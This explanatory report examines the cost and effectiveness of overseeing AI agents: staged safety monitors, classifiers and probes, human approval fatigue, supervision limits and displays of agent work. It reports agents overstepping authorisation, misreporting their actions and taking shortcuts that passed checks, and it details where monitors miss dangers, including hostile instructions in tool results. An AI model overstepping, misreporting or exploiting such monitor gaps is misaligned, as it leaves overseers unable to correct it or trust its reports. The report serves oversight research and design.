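| Check | False-alarm rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real overstepping actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then slow check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow check removes most false alarms. Of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast check alone would wrongly block 850, and the two together would block 40. If the same rates held for the invoice agent's 200 daily payments, wrongly blocked payments would fall from 17 a day to fewer than one. Each false alarm requires a retry by the agent or some attention from a person. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of people who handle alerts in security operations centres experience burnout, and that false positives add to their workload.

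The slow check also lets more harmful actions through. It reviews only actions that the fast check flagged, so it can release a harmful action but can't catch one that the fast check allowed, which means that adding it can't lower the miss rate.

How far the miss rate rose is much less certain. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overstepping, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. The 17% miss rate therefore represents about nine actions, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any overstepping that nobody noticed. The synthetic set is larger and shows a similar rise, but Anthropic generated those cases, and they cover only attempts to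 send data where it shouldn't go.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A similar monitor for the invoice agent might identify an account number as new but still treat the clerk's instruction to "pay everything overdue" as permission to use it.

Anthropic gives this monitor only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages because the agent might give a persuasive but false reason for an action, and the results of the agent's tools because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. A separate detector screens those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

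Hiding the agent's messages and the tool results makes the monitor harder to mislead, but it also removes useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The same design, applied strictly to invoices, would hide the supplier record that shows whether an account number is correct. In Anthropic's tests, showing the monitor the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at judging the overstepping actions. Hiding the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the monitor then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

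Anthropic has since given the monitor some of the missing context in a more controlled way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor now receives facts such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the monitor before and after Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. The 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17% because the test cases differ, and Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

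Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. It originally said that the mode was arguably worse than carefully approving each action, although in its later tests the monitor caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. At launch, Anthropic said only that auto mode may have a "small impact" on tokens, cost and delay. In August it stopped charging users on several plans for the monitor's tokens, so Anthropic now bears that cost.

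### Why two checks can cost less than one

Suppose that the fast check costs 1 unit of computation and the slow one costs 20. (These figures are invented.) At the measured false-alarm rate, 8.5% of harmless actions go on to the slow check, so the average cost of checking a harmless action is

1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7

Running the slow check on every action would take 20 units of computation per action, so staging saves about 86%. With these figures, staging uses less computation until the fast check flags 95% of actions. If a unit takes a tenth of a second, more than nine in ten harmless actions wait that long, and the rest wait just over two seconds.

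Giving every action the slow check would probably not catch much more. Of the 17% that auto mode misses, the fast check lets through 6.6 percentage points. The slow check releases the other 10.4, and would presumably release those same actions if it worked alone. Judging by the same 52 examples, a company that paid more than seven times as much would at best reduce the miss rate from 17% to about 10%.

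Anthropic has made a larger saving with its constitutional classifiers, which watch conversations for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that it generates from a written set of rules, the "constitution". The first generation increased computing costs by 23.7%, whereas the new one adds about 1%, according to Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, show how the cost changed from one design to the next, with the older system's overhead set at 100:

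| System | Relative computing overhead | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attacks | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks of questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

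Reading questions and answers together made the system harder to defeat but raised the computational overhead by half. Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about a tenth of the traffic to the larger one. The overhead fell by a factor of 5.4, partly because of this two-stage design and partly because newer models and better engineering had already cut the larger classifier's computation to about a third.

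After that change, the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. It used about a third as much computation per input as the larger one, but it ran on every input. Making the larger classifier more efficient would therefore have saved very little, and the next big reduction had to come from the small one.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a score as a fixed weighted sum of numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many. Anthropic had already found in 2025 that a method adding one layer's worth of computation could slightly outperform a separate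 classifier that added about 25% overhead, though it hadn't yet tested the method against attackers who adapted to it.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The computation figures are more certain than the robustness ranking. Testers found two serious weaknesses in the single classifier, five in the first two-stage system and one in the final version, so a few more discoveries could change the order. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents a model over the internet usually depends on the provider to run one.

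Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% cover different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that one company monitors more efficiently. Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for one family of dangerous subjects, while OpenAI's investigators may have to reconstruct what an agent did over many hours and decide whether it had permission. OpenAI also has less confidence in its probes, the stage that uses the least compute. Diario TI reports that the company is still studying whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI sends its frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewer model, which uses more compute.

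## What human approval costs and how much it catches

A monitor usually returns a result within seconds, but a human reviewer may be in a meeting and not see the request right away. The delay at an approval gate depends mostly on how soon someone looks at the agent's request, and a faster model doesn't shorten it.

### Why a faster agent saves so little

If an agent takes its actions one after another, the time for the whole task is

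total time = n × (a + g × w)

where n is the number of actions, a is the agent's average time per action, g is the share of actions that need approval, and w is the average wait for an approval. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions of six seconds each. Without gates it finishes in 10 minutes. If one action in ten needs approval and each approval takes three minutes to arrive, the waits add 30 minutes and the task takes 40.

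If a company buys a model twice as fast, the agent's working time falls from ten minutes to five, but the task still takes 35 minutes because the other 30 are spent waiting for approval. Halving either the wait at each gate or the number of gates would save 15 minutes.

The formula overstates the delay when the agent can do other work while it waits. The invoice agent can set a doubtful payment aside and carry on with the other 199. But the average doesn't account for deadlines. If the clerk answers ten minutes after the bank's five o'clock release, that payment waits until the next day.

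Reviewing requests may take up only a small part of the time an assistant waits for approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent a total of 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds per request. At that pace, the ten requests in the example above would take 80 seconds of a person's attention over half an hour of waiting.

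Cutting the number of requests saves proportionally less attention. A second group in Yan's study saw only ten requests, because a model had already allowed the other eight actions, but its members spent 120 seconds, or 12 seconds per request. Removing 44% of the requests saved only about 16% of the time, probably because the model had removed the easy ones.

### What the reviewers cost

For some agents, human oversight costs far more than computation. *Where AI agents pay off* (McKinsey, 2026) puts oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a customer service agent in banking, and tokens at 20 to 25%. On these figures, halving the price of tokens would cut variable costs by 10 to 12.5%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut them by 35 to 37.5%.

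The figure has begun to circulate as a finding. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites it to argue that banks should reserve human approval for riskier decisions. But McKinsey gives no sample or method, so the figure is best read as a consultant's estimate for one kind of work. It leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. For tasks that need a lot of computation, such as writing code, McKinsey expects token costs to matter much more.

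An agent can be a good investment even when human review is expensive. In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and the total cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. McKinsey expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20% of the runs in this kind of work. It advises redesigning the process so that fewer cases need a specialist, rather than focusing on the model's price.

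Reviewing is also tiring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers who use programming agents. While 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The tasks most often rated this way were understanding code they hadn't written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and dealing with doubt about whether the output was correct and complete.

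### How many agents one person can supervise

If an agent can work alone for a while, its supervisor can use the time to look after another one. Researchers who study robots worked out the limit about twenty years ago. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it to restore its performance. The largest number of robots that one person can manage is

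(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, call the number of robots one person can control at once the fan-out of a human-robot team. If each robot can run alone for 15 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the operator can attend to three others before returning to the first, so the fan-out is four.

Data on Claude Code allow a rough estimate of how many software agents one person could supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic did not measure review times, but if a person needs 30 seconds to review such a turn, the formula gives (45 + 30) / 30, or 2.5 agents. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 by January 2026,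 then shortened slightly. If a 45-minute turn takes five minutes to review, one person could supervise ten agents.

Ten agents per person is an optimistic estimate. Only one turn in a thousand lasted as long as 45 minutes. An agent's turn can also last longer than its neglect time, which is how long it can safely run alone. If it misunderstands its task in the second minute, it has 43 more minutes to make things worse. A person with ten agents would also have to review without a break, because ten five-minute reviews fill the whole 50-minute cycle.

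Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently, and note that people need time to catch up when they switch between robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, used simulated drones to estimate the effect of such delays. When they included the time drones spent waiting for their operator, predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of what was happening. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even with a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions. The same reductions would lower a capacity of ten agents to about three to six.

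*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) also found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots a person can handle, because they ignore the difference between how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator believes it can. A nervous clerk who checks an agent every two minutes, when it could safely run for twenty, gets little benefit from its independence. Still, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier research in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots at once.

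Agents have become more independent since the turn data were collected in early 2026. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under its previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic. One person may still not be able to supervise nine times as many agents. The formula depends only on the ratio between the two times, so if a run nine times as long takes nine times as long to review, the answer is still 2.5. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he usually keeps three or four sessions going in parallel. One engineer's habit is weak evidence, but it roughly fits the drone research.

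Each agent also takes longer to finish when the clerk supervises more of them. If two agents stop in the same minute, one has to wait while she deals with the other, and this happens more often as she approaches her limit. The wait w in the first formula therefore depends on how many agents she supervises.

### How closely people read the requests

The calculations so far assume that the person approving a request reads it. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts bypassed, and by June 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, often broad enough to let the agent run almost any program.

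Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission requests. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if 97% of requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97%.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which shows that people don't approve everything. The gap reflects some mixture of closer attention and more frequent reasons to object, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. A plan contains far more to disagree with than a request to list the files in a folder, and a user may reject a plan because she has thought of a better one.

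The survey by Wu and colleagues gives better evidence of inattention. In it, 64% of developers said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully may still approve commands carelessly, and a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

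Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Among developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. Most of the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how carelessly they approve actions. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These figures are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers. The true rates may well be higher, since few people exaggerate their own carelessness.

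Fatigue is only one reason people keep approving requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds habit and pressure to deliver, and warns toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants. If a company trained its invoice agent to skip any question a clerk had answered "yes" fifty times, the agent might stop asking questions she had said yes to only because she was impatient.

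Approval requests are often hard to judge. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows any code in the file to run. Of the 290 reports about agents and files that the paper examined, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved a prompt that hadn't told the user enough to make an informed decision. These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people don't file reports when it works, but they show that some failures would have occurred however alert the user was.

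### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Researchers can measure how many dangerous actions people catch only if they know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

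The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

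If every command had needed permission from both the monitor and the tester, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the monitor would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but every request would have had to wait. But Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. The table suggests that these testers would have been little help with that 11%, since they blocked only six of the 116.

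People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed the same. That looks like approval fatigue, although testers who click through requests quickly would also reach their fiftieth request sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the test at random. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

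Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and wanted to make auto mode its default. The set-up may also have made people look worse than they are. The testers were working on somebody else's project, had nothing of their own to lose, and may not have known what a normal command would look like there. But they had no deadline for a real product, and they knew they were being assessed, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers blocked, which matters because a gate that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command and still be useless.

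The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a clerk who receives three requests a day about her own company's money. It is much more relevant to a developer who receives hundreds of one-line commands, which was the situation Anthropic wanted to change.

### When people get plain descriptions

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication of the tester study. The closest independent test is Yan's, which had 113 participants and differed in almost every respect. Its simulated assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Each approval request described the action in ordinary words, including any amount or recipient.

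People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that the task did not require. Much of what they missed was a harmless-looking call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 participants allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%. They were best at stopping a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which only seven people allowed. They also allowed 94% of the actions that the task did require, so they weren't just refusing everything.

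The difference between 13.6% and 59.6% can't all be credited to plain language. Yan's participants saw 18 requests in about eleven minutes, so they had little time to grow tired. Seven of those requests should have been refused, compared with one in an entire session for Anthropic's testers, and rare problems are much harder to spot. Some of Yan's "overreach" was also arguably welcome. A participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, even though nobody had asked the assistant to buy it.

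The results from the group with the automated reviewer are a warning about a popular arrangement, in which a model flags actions and a person decides whether to allow them. The reviewer flagged all seven excessive actions, but the participants approved 46% of them. Similarly, if a monitor catches 90% of forged payments and a clerk approves half of the ones referred to her, the company stops 45%. The reviewer in this group could only refer actions to a person, whereas in Claude Code's auto mode a block normally stands and the agent must look for another way.

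A third group set its own rules in advance, deciding whether the assistant could take each kind of action freely, only after asking, or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Writing the rules may have made participants more comfortable approving requests, but the study can't establish this because their rules determined which requests they saw.

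### Harm and output in real use

Experiments can't show whether approval prevents harm in ordinary work, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

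These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they could mislead if Anthropic's systems flag one mode more readily than the other. If, hypothetically, the systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic would need to publish the flagging rates to rule this out.

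Users also choose their mode, and have good reason to choose manual approval for dangerous work. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks every action himself when a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions, even if approval prevents some of them, because the work in those sessions is more dangerous.

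The figure for output has a similar weakness. Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project's shared code). Anthropic doesn't describe the comparison group or say whether the requests were accepted. Developers who were already more productive may have switched sooner, and an agent that runs without interruption may split the same work into more requests. The waiting-time formula makes some gain in speed very likely, but the 25% figure doesn't measure that gain.

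### Approving plans instead of commands

People seem to be better at noticing that an agent has misunderstood them than at noticing that a command is dangerous. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

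This fits the high rejection rate for plans. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. To judge a command, she has to know what it will do to the system. Approving a plan is also faster. In the example at the start of this section, one three-minute wait for the plan would replace ten waits for individual actions, cutting the task from 40 minutes to 13.

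A plan can cover only the information the agent has when writing it. "Pay every invoice due today" would look reasonable to the clerk at nine in the morning, but the forged email with the new account number might arrive at ten. She would still need an approval gate for changed bank details. If that gate stopped the agent once, for another three minutes, the task would take 16 minutes.

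## What a supervisor can follow, and how automation weakens it

Whether the clerk is approving a plan or a single payment, she has to judge it from what appears on her screen. Showing her more may not help, because her reading time is limited and every routine line leaves less of it for the lines that matter.

Suppose a supervisor has ten minutes to review an invoice agent's log of 1,000 entries from one day, and each entry takes her ten seconds to read. She can read 60 entries, so if she picks them at random, she has a 6% chance of seeing the one payment to a forged account. If the log lists only the day's 200 payments, her chance rises to 30%. If it lists only payments to accounts whose details have changed, she might have just three entries to read, which would take half a minute. This last list is the best of the three for catching this error, but it would omit a duplicate payment to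 an account whose details have not changed.

Real logs can be worse than this. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an earlier study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The evidence is also scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, so even a patient reader may not discover why an agent changed course.

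### Four ways to show an agent's work

The reading times below are rough estimates for the invoice clerk.

| Display | What it reveals | What it hides | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full action record | Every logged step, in order | The important step, among hundreds of routine ones | Nearly three hours for 1,000 entries |
| Summary | The result and the main steps | Mistakes inside a step, and anything the summary leaves out | About a minute |
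| Plan shown beforehand | What the agent intends to do, before money moves | Whatever the agent finds or changes later | About a minute |
| Alert | One suspicious event | Every problem the monitor misses | Seconds to read, minutes to investigate |

A summary is only as reliable as the account it is based on. In the formative study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one visible in the screenshot. A supervisor who reads only the list cannot detect this kind of error.

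Supervisors can make a similar mistake with an agent's plan. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. But agents revise their plans when they run into problems, and the supervisor may never see the revision.

Some newer displays combine several formats. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a programming agent's actions as a branching diagram, marks errors in red and gives a summary when the user clicks on a step. One user saw from the last step that his agent had finished its research but had not produced the web page he wanted. He followed the red marks and found that the agent lacked permission to save files. Marking errors this way works well when the software can recognise them, but a payment to a forged account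 would go through normally, so the display would not mark it.

### Testing the displays on people

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft, where most of the researchers work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

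In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once using the standard display, which lists the agent's actions alongside summaries and screenshots. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained two.

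The second study compared three shorter displays, with the full record still available. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps. The cited text explained the answer and linked each claim to a screenshot. The checklist showed which of the user's requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
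|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Participants did best with the checklist but took more than two minutes longer. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. For the invoice agent, "read invoice, checked supplier, sent payment" would describe a fraudulent payment as well as a genuine one.

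For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record, so clicking a requirement brought up the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average checking time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
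| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. People correctly rejected answers about 41 seconds faster with the new display, but the confidence interval for that difference also includes zero. The clearest change was for the worse. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display, though with so few participants even this confidence interval only just excludes zero.

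The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. An automatic version could add its own mistakes. But participants could search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which a clerk with 200 invoices a day couldn't do. This extra checking may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

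The timing of a check may matter more than its layout. A finished spreadsheet contains the results of an agent's decisions but shows little of how the agent made them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that people who oversaw an agent step by step caught errors they would not have found in a later review. However, this requires the person to stay with the agent as it works. Seeing an error also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which oversight strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

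### Errors that raise no alarm

People deal with a problem much better when something alerts them to it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and had an error that they missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

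Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairs, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of reading would have been enough.

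A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, a company should not assume that one blocked forgery will keep its clerk alert for the rest of the day.

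### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, studied a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. The scientists run the agents under set conditions and then examine the results and logs, rather than watching continuously.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they audited how the agent had reached its answer.

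The invoice agent could take a similar shortcut by comparing each bill with the supplier's previous one without opening the delivery records. On a day when every delivery arrived, every payment would be correct, and an audit of the payments alone would find nothing wrong. The company would learn of the problem when a delivery failed to arrive.

The laboratory also provides an example of monitoring that takes less effort than reading everything. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A scientist, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines didn't follow this pattern, Ryo could see at a glance that something had gone wrong, without reading the agent's log.

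Some errors don't show in the plot. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The lines would still alternate and the plot would look plausible. Passi and Singh recommend building live monitoring around a few such cues, chosen because they reveal important failures. But their example shows how an expert checks an analysis, and they didn't measure whether cues help someone supervise an agent while it runs. For the clerk, a useful cue might be the total paid that day to accounts added within the past week, which would normally be close to zero, so a sudden rise would be easy to spot.

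Passi and Singh use "steering" to mean shaping the work before it starts. The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in their instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent had to fill in more of the method, which exposed its mistaken assumptions. Detailed instructions might give the agent so much of the method that its success would be weak evidence of its ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but the detailed version used more tokens and so cost more.

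The clerk doesn't need to test the agent's ability, so she can explain as much of the method as she likes, but anticipating every case takes time. Passi and Singh's fieldwork doesn't show how often agents take shortcuts, because it consists of detailed cases from one laboratory. Conditions there were also unusually favourable for oversight, since the scientists were experts whose job was to look for faults.

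### The ironies of automation

Supervising an agent may become harder as the agent improves. Suppose a clerk checks the 200 invoices an agent processes each day. If the agent gets one in 20 wrong, she encounters ten errors a day and soon learns what they look like. If it gets one in 2,000 wrong, she encounters one error every ten working days, after approving 1,999 correct invoices.

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skills and awareness needed to step in. Automation takes over the routine work that teaches people how a system behaves, and leaves them the rare, difficult cases.

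A person's perception and understanding of what is happening around her is usually called situation awareness. A clerk who pays invoices herself knows that one supplier always bills late and that another is disputing a delivery. If she only watches an agent pay them, she may see the same payments without noticing that one makes no sense.

A meta-analysis published in 2014 tested for this trade-off by combining 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given kind of work or took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They used Kendall's tau, which measures whether two rankings move together on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means no consistent relationship.

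| Measure | Number of experiments | Average relationship with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine results and made it harder for people to take over when the automation failed. The evidence on workload is weaker, because the average effect fell just short of statistical significance and people in two experiments reported more work with more automation. The tau values describe only the direction and consistency of each effect, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%.

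The trade-off looked steeper when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In the six experiments where it did so, the relationship with routine performance was +0.68, and the relationship with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The second figure is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same body of research, doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces. In the experiments that measured breakdowns, the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. But an agent that makes a typical mistake, such as misreading an account number, carries on as usual, so the clerk first has to realise that anything is wrong. The experiments make it reasonable to expect the same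 trade-off with agents, which choose and carry out actions, but we can't use them to predict its size.

Supervisors probably find it even harder to follow an agent's work if they do something else while it runs. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of research on drivers, found that situation awareness deteriorated when people using either kind of automation turned to other tasks. Eight of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to do other work while the agent ran, which would mean returning to a job without having seen its earlier steps.

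### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People who supervise agents get less practice because they do less of the work, and they have to follow more information than they can absorb. As their judgement weakens, they rely more on signs such as a fluent explanation or a tidy plan.

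The agent could then get worse too. If a developer trains on approvals as evidence of success, a tired supervisor's approvals will reward plans that are easy to approve. The next version may produce smoother summaries that get even less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop. Developers could interrupt it by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was correct.

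Evidence about agents supports the first part of the argument better than the rest. In the experiments with Magentic-UI and the programming agent, people missed errors, often with high confidence. These experiments lasted a single session or less, so they can't show a lasting loss of skill. For that, Mitchell and colleagues draw on older automation, people's accounts of their own decline, and research on other uses of AI. One such study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task very different from supervising payments.

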